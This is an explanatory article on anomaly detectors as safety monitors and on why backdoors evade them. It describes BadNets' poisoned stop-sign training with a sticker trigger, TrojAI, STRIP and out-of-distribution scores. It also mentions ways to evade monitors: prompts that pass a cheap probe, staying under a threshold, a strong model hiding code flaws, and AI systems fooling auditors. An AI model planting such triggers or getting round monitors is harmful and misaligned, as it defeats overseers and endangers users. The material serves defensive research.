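# Anomaly detection as a safety tool for narrow AI systems, and its weakness against backdoors

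## What anomaly detectors and backdoors are

An anomaly detector scores how far a case departs from normal cases and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. The case may be a photograph, a bank transfer, a burst of network traffic or the internal state of another program. Engineers use anomaly detectors to catch situations that an AI system cannot handle. A backdoor, or Trojan, is hidden behaviour that someone has planted in an AI model. It appears only when the input contains a particular pattern or condition, called the trigger. Backdoors are hard for these detectors to catch because whoever planted the backdoor also chose the trigger, and had good reason to choose one that escapes notice.

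A narrow AI system does a single bounded task. For example, a car might use a camera and a neural network to sort road signs into stop, speed limit and warning signs. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) trained a system of this kind in *BadNets*, the work that introduced backdoors in image classifiers. They used a dataset of 8,612 images of US signs, and the system classified 90.0% of test signs correctly on average.

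### A detector beside the classifier

A network that can only answer "stop", "speed limit" or "warning" will give one of those answers even to an advertising poster, often with high confidence. The builder therefore adds a second program, an anomaly detector. It relies on a trusted set of examples that the builder knows to be clean and uses to define what is normal. Here, the set might be a few thousand sign photographs that the firm's own staff took and checked. The detector gives each new picture an anomaly score, which is higher the less the picture resembles the trusted set. A crude version measures the distance to the nearest trusted picture. If the score is below a threshold, the car uses the classifier's answer. Otherwise, the car warns the driver and hands over control, as Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021) prescribe in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* for scenes that a driving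 system never encountered in training.

A detector can follow this procedure without understanding what a stop sign is for. This distinguishes it from a capable overseer, meaning a human expert or a strong general AI that can judge whether an output is right or harmful. An alarm therefore doesn't show that an output is wrong. A detector can also miss errors. The classifier that Gu and colleagues trained misread about one in ten ordinary signs, and a detector would have no basis for flagging a misread sign that looked like the others. The survey *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) uses a separate term, misclassification detection, for the search for wrong answers on familiar inputs.

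An anomaly is any case that departs from the builder's definition of normal. The term "out-of-distribution input" is narrower and means an input from a different source or kind of data than the system learned from. Yang and colleagues distinguish two kinds of departure. A parking sign is a semantic shift for the three-category network, since the right answer is not on its list. A stop sign under snow is a covariate shift, since the snow changes the picture without changing the right answer. Most research on out-of-distribution detection aims to catch semantic shifts, because people expect a good classifier to handle covariate shifts. For high-risk tasks such as classifying medical images, however, Yang and colleagues think it reasonable for a system to refuse any input that deviates from its training data at all.

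*Self-Supervised Anomaly Detection in Computer Vision and Beyond* (2022) notes that some authors use anomaly, novelty, outlier and out-of-distribution interchangeably, while others distinguish between them. In its example, where horses are normal, a zebra is an anomaly and a new breed of horse is a novelty. Distinguishing outlier detection matters for backdoors because, as Yang and colleagues define it, it has no trusted set of data. All the data arrive together, and the majority counts as normal. That assumption may be adequate for removing a few stray examples from a dataset, but it is riskier when somebody may have planted many of them.

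### Counting hits and false alarms

Suppose ten pictures pass the camera, six normal and four anomalous, and the detector gives them the following scores. The numbers are invented.

| Picture | Truth | Anomaly score |
|---|---|---|
| Stop sign in daylight | normal | 5 |
| Speed-limit sign in daylight | normal | 10 |
| Warning sign in daylight | normal | 15 |
| Stop sign at dusk | normal | 20 |
| Stop sign with a yellow sticker | anomalous | 30 |
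| Speed-limit sign in rain | normal | 35 |
| Parking sign | anomalous | 55 |
| Stop sign half under snow | normal | 60 |
| Advertising poster | anomalous | 80 |
| Frame from a faulty camera | anomalous | 90 |

With the threshold at 50, the detector flags three of the four anomalies, so its true-positive rate, the share of anomalies flagged, is 75%. It also flags the snowy stop sign, one of six normal pictures, so its false-positive rate is about 17%. Lowering the threshold to 25 makes the detector flag the stickered stop sign, which raises the true-positive rate to 100%, but it also flags the rainy speed-limit sign, which doubles the false-positive rate to 33%. At 70, the detector raises no false alarms but misses half the anomalies.

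AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, describes a detector without fixing a threshold. The curve plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate as the threshold moves. The area under it equals the chance that a random anomalous case scores higher than a random normal one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. Here, four anomalous and six normal pictures make 4 × 6 = 24 pairs. The faulty frame and the poster each outscore all six normal pictures, the parking sign outscores five, and the stickered stop sign outscores four. The anomalous picture therefore scores higher in 21 of the 24 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.875.

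Research papers differ in which class they call positive, so it helps to check before reading their results. Yang and colleagues count normal cases as positive, so their "false positives" are anomalies the detector missed. The choice doesn't affect AUROC, but it changes the meaning of figures such as "false-positive rate at 95% true-positive rate". In their convention, this is the share of anomalies that the detector lets pass when it accepts 95% of normal cases.

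AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. TrojAI, a programme of the US intelligence community's research agency IARPA that ran contests in finding backdoored models, came to prefer it for that reason. According to the programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the contests first used cross entropy, which severely penalises confident wrong answers. The early detectors were often right about which models had backdoors, but their probabilities were poorly calibrated, and teams spent much of their time adjusting and clipping them to protect their results. Switching to AUROC ended this, but someone still has to choose the threshold at which a detector raises an alarm.

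### Backdoors and triggers

Suppose the car maker bought the sign classifier from a contractor and, before accepting it, measured its accuracy on test images the contractor had never had. Gu and colleagues showed that this check is not enough. They poisoned the training data, which means they planted corrupted examples in it. These were copies of stop-sign pictures with a small yellow square on the sign and the label "speed limit". The share of such examples in the data is called the poisoning rate. The poisoned network's average accuracy on clean signs was 89.3%, against 90.0% for a network trained without the corrupted examples. When the yellow square was present, the poisoned network classified 90.3% of stop signs as speed-limit signs.

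That 90.3% is the attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs on which the backdoor produces the attacker's output. With a picture of a bomb or a flower as the trigger, the rate was 94.2% and 93.7% respectively. The researchers also stuck a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign near their office, and the network labelled their photograph of it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. The backdoor was not perfectly hidden, since accuracy on ordinary speed-limit signs dropped from 88.3% to 76.3% in the version with the bomb trigger. But a buyer without a clean version of the network for comparison would struggle to recognise the lower accuracy as a sign of tampering.

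According to the TrojAI documentation, an attacker wants a trigger that is rare in normal operation, so that the backdoor does not go off during testing and arouse suspicion, and that the attacker can produce at will or at least predict. The model should also behave normally when the trigger is absent, which distinguishes backdoors from cruder poisoning that makes a model perform badly in general. An attacker with access to the finished model can also insert a backdoor without poisoning, by directly altering its weights, the numbers set during training.

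A backdoor differs from an adversarial example, which is an input altered to make a model err. An adversarial example exploits a flaw already present in a network that nobody has tampered with, and the attacker has to search for a change to the input that works. Gu and colleagues describe such inputs as bugs in non-malicious models. They cite earlier work by Evtimov and others, who computed sticker patterns that made an untampered network misread a stop sign. Those researchers could use only patterns that the network was already vulnerable to. An attacker who plants a backdoor chooses the sticker first and then trains the network to misread signs that carry it, so the sticker can be plain.

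In one *BadNets* experiment, a backdoor was meant to make the network give a random wrong answer for any sign with a yellow square on it. A network without the backdoor classified 90.0% of clean signs correctly and 82.0% of signs with the square. The backdoored network classified only 1.3% of signs with the square correctly, so nearly all of the damage comes from the backdoor rather than the square itself.

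Backdoors can be hard to distinguish from other weaknesses from the outside. Reese and colleagues write that if a small patch reliably changes a model's answer, the cause could be a backdoor or an adversarial example, and a consistent error may just mean bad training. TrojAI's evaluators therefore tried to make their test models accurate and resistant to adversarial examples, but false positives remained a serious problem. The programme also found "natural Trojans", shortcuts that a model learns from its data without an attacker's involvement, such as an association between cows and grass. Somebody could exploit such a shortcut much as they would a planted trigger. A backdoor is defined by how the weakness got there, which a detector cannot observe directly.

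### Three questions that need different evidence

People use "detecting a backdoor" to mean quite different tasks. *DeBackdoor* (2025) sorts defences into those that filter inputs to a running model, those that isolate poisoned training data and those that inspect the model itself.

| Question | What receives a score | When | What the checker must have |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this input suspicious? | One picture from the camera | While the car is driving | The running model, usually with some clean examples |
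| Is this training set suspicious? | Each training example | Before or after training | The training data |
| Is this model suspicious? | The whole network | Before the car maker installs it | The model, sometimes with other models for comparison |

*TED++* (2025) compares the input check to a firewall. The check has to finish before the car reaches the junction, whereas checks on data or on a finished model can run offline without that time limit. *SoK* (2025), a review of how researchers evaluate backdoor defences, also draws this distinction. A defender's access often determines which checks are possible. A firm that downloads a finished network may never see the training data, which is why TrojAI concentrated on inspecting models.

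Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. The sign classifier could run for a year without receiving an image of a yellow sticker, and its backdoor would still be there. A clean training set does not rule out a backdoor either, because someone may have changed the weights later. A strange input can also reach a network that has no backdoor, as the advertising poster did. And a scan that correctly reports a backdoor may not identify which stickers trigger it.

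The metrics also mean different things for input checks and model checks. A false-positive rate of 5% means that an input check interrupts the driver for one normal sign in twenty, while a model check leads a buyer to reject one clean network in twenty, which is annoying but may be tolerable. TrojAI's AUROC figures are for model checks. Its evaluators built 19,264 models for the contests and planted backdoors in roughly half of them, presumably a far higher share than any real buyer encounters.

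### From statistics to AI safety

Statisticians first looked for outliers in order to discard them, since a few extreme values can distort an average or a fitted line. In computer security, outliers are worth finding because they may be signs of an intrusion. In 1986 Dorothy Denning proposed detecting intruders by building profiles of normal activity on a computer system and flagging departures from them. The main alternative matches activity against signatures of known attacks, so it can find only attacks for which somebody has already written a signature. Profiles of normal activity don't require signatures, but they produce false alarms when honest users do something new.

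The same reasoning entered AI safety through a research agenda, *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, in which Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021) divided the field into robustness, monitoring, alignment and systemic safety. Monitoring meant identifying hazards, and included work on anomaly detection, outputs that represent a model honestly, and hidden functionality such as backdoors. They wanted anomaly detectors to alert AI operators to hazards, like the warning systems in nuclear power plants and air traffic control. They asked for high recall (the true-positive rate) and few false alarms, because operators who hear too many alarms start ignoring them. They also expected malicious users to favour new methods, since familiar misuse is easier to spot and block. At the time, they wrote, detectors for large-scale images could not reliably flag even random noise.

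*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) uses a rough equation from risk analysis, in which risk is the product of hazard, exposure and vulnerability. Monitoring with an anomaly detector reduces exposure. In the car, the detector does not make the classifier better at reading parking signs, but it can stop the car from acting on the classifier's readings. The paper treats the detector as one layer of defence among several, and as a possible trigger for a fail-safe.

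In their 2021 agenda, Hendrycks and colleagues illustrated backdoors with a face-recognition system that controls a building's door and admits anyone wearing a certain piece of jewellery. They listed backdoors as a separate problem from anomaly detection, and called for dedicated backdoor detectors and ways to find poisoned training data. They wanted researchers to test both in contests between attackers and auditors, with each side adapting to the other.

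## Why use an anomaly detector instead of a capable overseer

An anomaly detector cannot judge outputs the way a capable overseer can, so the case for using one depends on other advantages. Supporters argue that it needs no examples of failure, uses few resources, handles data that an overseer interprets poorly, has no goals of its own, and makes different mistakes from the system it monitors. Some of these reasons are stronger than others.

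### The same landing, checked two ways

An air taxi must not land on a pad where somebody is standing. *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components* (Torens, Jünger and colleagues, 2025) describes a system at the German Aerospace Center that checks for this. A small neural network looks for people in pictures from a downward-facing camera. The researchers flew it on a six-rotor drone over an airfield, using mannequins in place of people, and ran two monitors alongside it.

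One monitor compares the drone's altitude, speed, camera angle and position with fixed limits, such as 20 and 50 metres for altitude, the range the researchers planned for their training pictures. The other reduces each picture to four numbers (brightness, saturation, entropy and the amount of edges) and compares them with those of the training pictures. A safety switch treats the network's output as trustworthy only if neither monitor raises an alarm. The video also goes to an operator on the ground, who could act as the capable overseer.

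The table below compares the monitors with an attentive operator. The entries are inferences from the design, not flight results.

| Situation | The two monitors | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| The drone is at 80 metres | Alarm, because the altitude is over the limit | Sees small figures, but may not know that the network had no training at this height |
| Something blurs the lens | Probably an alarm, because the picture has fewer edges | Sees the blur |
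| Fresh white paint covers the pad | Possibly an alarm | Recognises paint |
| The network misses a person on the pad | No alarm | Can see the person |

The monitors do best on the altitude problem, where the danger comes from the network's training and the picture itself may look fine, while the operator does best on problems that require knowing what a person or a coat of paint is.

### Failures that nobody has listed

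Anthropic's Alignment Science team recommends anomaly detection in a list of research directions. Many monitors are classifiers trained on labelled examples of good and bad behaviour. But developers may not know in advance what a dangerous failure looks like, in which case they can't label examples of it. An anomaly detector needs only its trusted set. The team suggests running one alongside an ordinary monitor, so that the monitor catches typical harm and the detector flags highly unfamiliar inputs. People would then label the flagged inputs and use the labels to improve the monitor.

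This is a good reason to prefer a detector to a trained classifier, but a much weaker reason to prefer one to a capable overseer, because a capable overseer can recognize a danger without having seen it before. For example, a pilot who has never seen a fallen crane on a landing pad still knows not to land there.

Designers also build their ideas about failure into a detector when they choose what it measures. Torens and colleagues interviewed experts on environment perception before choosing their four image properties, which correspond to faults they had in mind. Very low brightness could mean underexposure, low saturation could mean haze, and low entropy goes with poor contrast. The detector would miss a fault that left all four measurements unchanged.

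Even when a detector can be built without examples of failure, testing it requires them. Torens and colleagues had to produce their own. They flew too high, too low and too fast, and tilted the camera by 45 degrees. For the last flight, they stuck three layers of transparent tape over the lens.

### The price of checking every input

The person-finding network processes up to 15 pictures a second, too many for an operator to study each one. A program that calculates four numbers per picture can run on the drone's own computer.

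The overseer of a language model is often another language model, and its compute can be measured as a share of the main model's. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared several ways of checking prompts for attempts to obtain biological weapons information. Some were separate classifiers, which have to process the whole prompt themselves. Others were linear probes, which calculate a score from a weighted sum of the main model's activations. The main model computes these activations anyway, so a probe adds very little work.

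| Check on each prompt | Extra computing, as a share of the main model's | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Probe, moving average over the prompt | about 0.1% | Between the 2% and 9% classifiers |
| Probe on a question added after the prompt | 3% | Between the 2% and 9% classifiers |
| Main model with its last layer retrained | about 4.25% | Close to the 25% classifier |
| Separate classifiers, in four sizes | 0.6%, 2%, 9% and 25% | Generally better with size |

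The figures of 0.1% and 4.25% are illustrative, because the true values depend on model details that Anthropic keeps confidential. Performance also depends a good deal on how the activations are read. A probe that averaged over the whole prompt had the same 0.1% overhead but did worse than the smallest classifier, probably because averaging dilutes the signal from a few dangerous words in a long text.

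These probes are supervised classifiers, not anomaly detectors. Cunningham and colleagues trained them on about 70,000 labelled prompts, half of which were attempts to get information about making biological weapons. An anomaly detector that reads the same activations should also need little extra compute, since the main model has already produced them. But we can't tell from the detection results in the table how well it would work.

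The study also gives a reason to combine a check that uses little compute with one that uses more. If the first check uses compute C₁, the second uses C₂, and a fraction f of harmless prompts goes on to the second, then the average compute per harmless prompt is C₁ + f × C₂. The probe uses 0.1% of the main model's compute. If the second check uses as much compute as the main model and the probe sends it 5% of harmless prompts, the total is 0.1% + 0.05 × 100%, or 5.1% of the main model's compute, instead of 100%. With the best low-compute checks, Cunningham and colleagues cut compute more than tenfold without a significant loss of performance. A detector's low compute use is therefore at least as good a reason to run it before an overseer as to use it instead of one.

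An attacker can exploit this arrangement by finding a prompt that passes the low-compute check, because the high-compute check then never runs on it. Cunningham and colleagues did not test their probes against people attacking the probes directly, and they say someone should do so before taking the results at face value.

### Readings that an overseer judges poorly

Nobody can judge a list of several thousand activations by eye the way a radiologist can judge a scan, and a column of sensor readings is not much easier. Suppose the motor of a waterworks pump draws more power than usual while the flow of water is low, but both readings are within their permitted ranges. An engineer checking each dial separately would find nothing wrong. But if power and flow have always risen together, the combination is strange and may mean a blockage. A detector that accounts for the correlation between readings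 would give it a high anomaly score. Torens and colleagues combined their four image properties using a measure that does this, the Mahalanobis distance.

A general AI that can write and run code could calculate the same statistic, and it would then be using an anomaly detector. So the advantage here comes from the calculation, which an overseer can also do.

Anthropic gives an example in which monitoring a model's activations might work better than checking its output. A weak model checks a stronger model's code for security flaws, but it may fail to spot a flaw, or the strong model may write its code so that the flaw is hard to find. Monitoring the strong model's activations might avoid both problems, because they correspond to its own reasoning and it has difficulty controlling them. Anthropic makes this argument about probes trained to recognise particular concepts, and warns that such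 probes may stop working when the data change, for example when engineers train a probe on synthetic examples of bad code and then apply it to code that the model wrote itself.

### Simplicity and different mistakes

Torens and colleagues define a picture's brightness as the average grey value of its pixels divided by 255, so an engineer can work out exactly which pictures fall outside a given limit. Aviation already has a use for monitors this simple in an approach called runtime assurance, where a monitor supervises a complex function that engineers cannot prove safe before deployment. When the function's output crosses a preset limit, the monitor switches control to a recovery function. This only helps if the monitor is easier to check than the function it supervises.

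A simple anomaly detector, such as a formula for brightness, has no goals, so nobody needs to worry that it will deceive them. Text can't persuade it either, whereas a language-based overseer has to read the text it is judging, and an attacker may be able to write text that changes its verdict. These advantages belong to simple detectors, and a detector that uses a second neural network to model normal data is harder to analyse, perhaps as hard as the system it monitors. An attacker who learns a simple detector's formula can still evade it by staying under the threshold.

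A second check is most useful when it fails on different cases from the first. Cunningham and colleagues found a little evidence of this. At some settings, a lightweight check followed by their strongest classifier did slightly better than that classifier alone. This is surprising because the lightweight check can only stop some prompts from reaching the classifier. They think the two made uncorrelated errors, so the lightweight check removed many more false alarms than real attacks. However, they used a fixed set of test prompts, and nobody was adapting to the checks. They also note that a probe may be less robust than a separate classifier under direct attack, partly because it is built into the model that the attacker is targeting.

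The drone's altitude and speed readings come from a flight controller, so a broken camera doesn't affect them. But the picture monitor uses the same camera as the person-finding network, and all of these programs run on one computer. Torens and colleagues acknowledge that independent hardware matters for certification, but they left it out of their test. A builder who wants a detector to fail for different reasons than the network it monitors has to give it different inputs, or at least different equipment.

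### Harmless novelty and ordinary-looking harm

The missed person on the landing pad shows the most serious weakness of a detector, which is that a picture can be ordinary by every measure the monitor has even when landing could kill someone. Each picture the network receives is 1,280 by 960 pixels, about 1.2 million in all. If a person fills 1,000 of those pixels and turns them from mid-grey to black, the average brightness of the picture falls by about 0.0004 on a scale from 0 to 1. No sensible threshold would pick up such a small change, because passing clouds would cause bigger ones all day.

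Fresh paint on the pad, by contrast, can change the picture a lot and raise the anomaly score without endangering anyone. Medical scans present the same problem. A scan from a new machine may get a high score even though the patient is healthy, while a scan with a small tumour that a diagnostic tool missed may look like thousands of healthy ones. A radiologist has a fair chance of judging both scans correctly.

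A stricter threshold doesn't solve this. Torens and colleagues describe the choice of threshold as a trade-off between the network's performance and its availability. Filtering out more of the unusual pictures should improve the network's performance on the rest, but the aircraft has no working person detection while the monitor is filtering them out. Somebody also has to deal with the alarms, and if that person is an expert, using the detector takes up expert time.

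### When a detector may flag everything unfamiliar

How much harmless novelty matters depends on the task. Erik Jenner distinguishes two cases in a discussion of *Empirical mechanistic anomaly detection*, a series of posts he wrote with Rehnberg and Daniels about flagging outputs that a model produced by an unusual internal process. In what he calls in-distribution anomaly detection, the builder is content to flag any input outside the trusted set's distribution. In off-distribution anomaly detection, the detector must accept some of those inputs as normal.

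In-distribution detection is easier than off-distribution detection. People must be able to confirm, with enough effort, that the trusted examples are sound, and they must collect enough of them to cover nearly all ordinary use. This checking can take a lot of effort because nobody has to repeat it for every input. Off-distribution detection requires the detector to generalise correctly from cases that people could check to harder cases that they could not. Jenner thinks this requires something more, such as an assumption about what neural networks tend to learn, and he is far from confident that the known proposals will work.

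One of his examples is a company staffed entirely by AI systems, whose owner wants to know if they are fooling the auditor. If a very thorough audit can establish what happened, the owner can pay for a few, use the honest cases as the trusted set, and flag whatever departs from it. But if the company begins to do things that are too complex to check even with a thorough audit, the trusted set will contain only the simpler activities, and the detector may flag most of the business.

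Narrow tasks often allow in-distribution detection. The landing system has one camera, a known range of heights and a known site. Its builders can write down the conditions it should work in and collect pictures from all of them. Refusing an unfamiliar case also causes fairly little disruption, because the aircraft can fly to another pad. A hospital that uses a tool for one kind of scan can likewise send anything unfamiliar to a radiologist, in line with the strict policy that Yang and colleagues defend for medical images.

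But what counts as normal can keep changing even in a narrow task. In intrusion detection, for example, honest users change their habits over time. The hospital faces the same problem when it replaces its scanner. Every scan is then unfamiliar, so the staff must either collect a new trusted set or hope that the old detector accepts harmless differences between the machines.

### Monitoring in aviation

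The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) included guidance on this kind of monitoring in the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning, published in March 2024. The guidance relies on an operational design domain, meaning the conditions in which a machine-learning component is designed to work. A manufacturer describes the domain by listing parameters such as altitude, with a range and a distribution for each. The permitted range for one parameter may depend on the value of another.

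EASA wants applicants to design systems that can monitor whether their inputs stay inside this domain, in both range and distribution. For example, an altitude of 49 metres is within a range of 20 to 50, but it is an unusual input if nearly all the training pictures came from below 30 metres. The guidance also calls for systems to indicate confidence in the component's outputs, monitor both the outputs and the confidence, and record the results. The objective on inputs does not prescribe a particular kind of detector.

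Torens and colleagues built their monitors with this guidance in mind, and their flights show why it covers both range and distribution. They completed twelve flights in October 2022 and recorded 6,993 pictures. Six flights had planned settings that broke a limit on altitude, speed or camera angle. Another had tape on the lens but planned settings within every limit, so only the picture monitor could have revealed the problem. They conclude that monitoring the domain can support both performance and safety. Their evidence comes from one airfield in good daylight, and they chose the limits partly by engineering judgement.

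A monitor at the edge of the domain doesn't measure how well the network works inside it. According to *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (Stefani, Christensen et al., 2026), EASA's guidelines also require applicants to demonstrate complete coverage of the domain, which means proving that it contains no critical gaps. Together, the two requirements amount to Jenner's in-distribution setting. The manufacturer must show that the system is reliable for everything inside the boundary, and the monitor reports anything outside it.

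None of this is settled law. EASA presents its 2024 concept paper as a first set of objectives, not definitive guidance. In November 2025 it proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, in response to the EU's AI Act. In June 2026 it released a proposed third issue of the concept paper, open for comment until 12 August (EASA, 2026). This issue extends the guidance to advanced automation, where the human user may be remote or absent. With no person on hand to notice problems, an automatic monitor presumably has to catch more of them.

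EASA (2026), in a paper for a September conference of civil aviation authorities, warned that operators may trust a system too much or too little, and that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. It suggested that regulators ask whether the expected human role is realistic in both normal and abnormal conditions. In the same paper, EASA says an AI tool may not need formal qualification if its outputs are fully and independently verified. Otherwise, if people rely on the outputs in safety-related work, EASA wants the tool qualified to a level that matches the risk. A capable overseer can therefore replace some of the evidence about a tool, but only if the overseer checks everything.

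### Choosing between them

A detector is the better choice when its builder can describe normal conditions and verify examples of them, when inputs arrive faster than an expert can judge them, and when the system can safely refuse an unfamiliar case. The landing system meets all three criteria as long as the aircraft has enough fuel to reach another pad. Without that fuel, a false alarm is itself dangerous, and someone needs to judge whether the unfamiliar shape on the pad is a person or just paint.

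A capable overseer is the better choice when harm can look ordinary or when harmless novelty is common, provided the overseer can handle the workload. If a clinic takes 40 scans a day, a radiologist can read every one, and a detector would add little except perhaps a warning that the scanner is faulty. At 4,000 scans a day, the clinic may have to use a detector to decide which ones the radiologist reads first.

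Many builders will want both a detector and an overseer. But if the overseer examines only the cases the detector flags, it will never see harm that looks ordinary. The builder can get some idea of how much the detector misses by also sending the overseer a random sample of unflagged cases. If the harm is rare, even a large sample may contain no examples, and the builder then has to choose between paying for the overseer to check everything and accepting a risk of unknown size.

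## Scoring inputs and setting the alarm threshold

The crude detector for road signs measured the pixel distance between a new picture and the nearest trusted one. This is a poor guide because two photographs of the same stop sign taken a step apart can differ in almost every pixel. Researchers have therefore designed other scores, and those in this section need only the input and the numbers a model outputs, so a car maker can use them even if the contractor keeps the classifier's inner layers secret. Here, a higher score always means a more unusual input, although several of the original papers use the opposite sign.

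### Likelihood under a generative model

A classifier learns to label pictures, whereas a generative model learns what its training pictures look like. Some generative models can calculate a density p(x) for any picture x, which ought to be high for pictures like those in the training data. The anomaly score is −log p(x). The classifier refuses to answer when the density is too low, because it probably saw too few similar examples in training to answer reliably. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2018) traces this idea to a 1994 paper by Bishop.

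The experiment used Glow, a generative model that calculates the density p(x) of a picture exactly. One copy was trained on CIFAR-10, which contains small colour photographs of things like dogs, horses and trucks, and another on pictures of clothing. Each copy then scored pictures from other datasets. The results are in bits per dimension, which is −log₂ p(x) divided by the number of values in the picture, so a lower figure means a more likely picture.

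| Glow's training data | Pictures scored | Average bits per dimension |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | The training photographs | 3.386 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | New CIFAR-10 photographs | 3.464 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | House numbers | 2.389 |
| Clothing | The training pictures | 2.902 |
| Clothing | New pictures of clothing | 2.958 |
| Clothing | Handwritten digits | 1.833 |

After training on CIFAR-10 photographs, Glow gave pictures of house numbers a higher likelihood than the photographs it had trained on. The difference between house numbers and new CIFAR-10 photographs was 1.075 bits per dimension, or about 3,300 bits per picture, since each picture has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values. Any threshold that flagged the house numbers would also flag most of the normal photographs. Two other kinds of generative model had the same problem. When Glow was trained on house numbers instead,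 it did not give CIFAR-10 photographs a higher likelihood.

The result is less strange because the most likely picture can differ greatly from a typical one. Suppose a picture consists of 3,072 independent values, each drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The picture with the highest density has every value at 0, like a plain grey image. A random draw almost never looks like that. Its squared values add up to about 3,072, so its log density is about 1,536 lower than the grey picture's. A picture from another dataset can therefore easily have a higher density than the training data if it is plainer. Nalisnick and colleagues give a similar explanation for a restricted version of Glow, where the density gap between the two datasets depends on their means and variances and on the curvature of the model's density.

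An obvious fix is to flag unusually high likelihoods as well as unusually low ones. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019) describes a test that does this for small groups of inputs by comparing their average likelihood with the value expected for normal data. The test still failed in some cases. When Glow was trained on celebrity faces, the likelihoods of CIFAR-10 photographs were even closer to the expected value than those of new faces, so no threshold could reliably reject the photographs without also rejecting faces.

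### Reconstruction error

An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input into a few numbers and then approximately rebuilds the input from them. If x̂ is the rebuilt version of x, the anomaly score is ‖x − x̂‖², the sum of the squared differences. The builder trains the autoencoder on normal data, hoping it will rebuild normal cases well and anomalies badly.

Bouman and Heskes (2025), in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable*, show that an autoencoder can rebuild anomalies well even when they are far from the normal data. Suppose the waterworks pump's power and flow are normally equal, in suitable units, and lie between 1 and 10. A linear autoencoder that compresses each reading to one number will learn the line on which power equals flow, and rebuild every reading as the nearest point on that line. If power is 9 and flow is 3, it rebuilds them as 6 and 6. The score is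 3² + 3² = 18, high enough to reveal the blockage. But if power and flow are both 1,000, the autoencoder rebuilds them perfectly and the score is 0.

A fixed limit on each reading, like the drone's altitude limit, would catch the second case immediately. No similarly simple limit exists for images, and Bouman and Heskes found that non-linear autoencoders also extrapolate this way, on both tabular data and real images.

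### Softmax confidence and energy

A sign classifier with three labels first computes three raw numbers called logits: z₁, z₂ and z₃. The softmax function turns them into probabilities that add up to 1. The probability of the first label, for instance, is

p₁ = exp(z₁) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + exp(z₃)).

The largest of these probabilities is the classifier's confidence in its answer. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, proposed using this confidence to detect anomalies, which amounts to an anomaly score of 1 minus the confidence. The method requires no second model or further training.

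The confidence is not a reliable probability. When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, its average confidence was 91%. They attribute this to the exponential function, which turns small differences between logits into large differences between probabilities. But a detector can still use confidence to separate noise from digits, because real digits usually received even higher confidence. The AUROC was 0.90 for noise and 0.85 for printed letters. It was much lower for some inputs that resembled the training data. For a part-of-speech tagger trained on the *Wall Street Journal*, the AUROC for words from blogs was 0.61.

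Softmax also discards information, because it depends only on the differences between logits. For example, two pictures with logits (2, 0, 0) and (12, 10, 10) get the same confidence. For the first, exp(2) is 7.39 and exp(0) is 1, so the confidence is 7.39 / (7.39 + 1 + 1) = 0.787. For the second, all three exponentials are larger by a factor of exp(10), which cancels in the division.

The energy score keeps the information that softmax discards. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, define it, in its simplest form, as

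E = −log(exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + exp(z₃)).

The logarithm of the sum, known as log-sum-exp, is 2.24 for the first picture and 12.24 for the second. The energies are therefore −2.24 and −12.24, so the first picture counts as more unusual. Roughly, the first picture gave the network little evidence for any label and the second gave it a lot of evidence for all three, but the same label led by the same margin both times.

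The logarithm of the confidence equals E plus the largest logit. For the first picture, that is −2.24 + 2 = −0.24, which is log 0.787. Liu and colleagues argue that adding the largest logit hurts detection, because normal inputs tend to have low energy and a high largest logit, so the two signals partly cancel. In their example, a CIFAR-10 photograph and a house number had confidences of 1.0 and 0.99, but energies of −11.19 and −7.11.

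The usual training loss depends only on the softmax probabilities, so adding 10 to every logit leaves it unchanged, and nothing in the loss fixes the overall level of the logits. This weakens the argument that training should lower the energy of normal inputs by raising the logit of the correct label, which dominates the sum used to compute energy. Training also pushes the other logits down. The builder therefore has to test whether unfamiliar inputs end up with higher energy than normal ones.

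Liu and colleagues had mixed results in their own tests of energy against softmax confidence. They trained a network on CIFAR-10, set the threshold so that 5% of normal pictures raised an alarm, and measured the share of anomalies missed across six other datasets. On average, softmax confidence missed 51% and energy missed 33%. But the average AUROC, which covers every threshold, rose only from 0.909 to 0.919 with energy, and AUROC fell on two of the six datasets. Further training the network to give high energy to a large collection of miscellaneous pictures cut the average share missed to about 3%. The builder has to supply unfamiliar pictures for this training, but not examples of the specific anomalies the system will meet.

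### Blending pictures to expose a trigger

None of these scores was designed to detect backdoors, and confidence is particularly unsuitable because a successful trigger often makes a network very confident in the wrong answer, as the Post-it note on the stop sign did. *STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) uses this high confidence as a warning sign.

STRIP blends the incoming picture with several clean pictures chosen at random. A normal stop sign blended with other road signs is hard to recognize, so the network's predictions should be uncertain. If the picture contains a trigger that still works after blending, the network will keep predicting the attacker's label with high confidence. Gao and colleagues illustrate this with a handwritten 8. The clean 8 produced varied predictions when blended with a 5, a 3, a 0 and a 7. After they added a small square to the corner of the 8, the backdoored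 network predicted 7 every time.

To measure the network's uncertainty, STRIP uses entropy. If the network gives a blended picture the probabilities y₁, y₂ and so on, its entropy in bits is

H = −(y₁ log₂ y₁ + y₂ log₂ y₂ + …).

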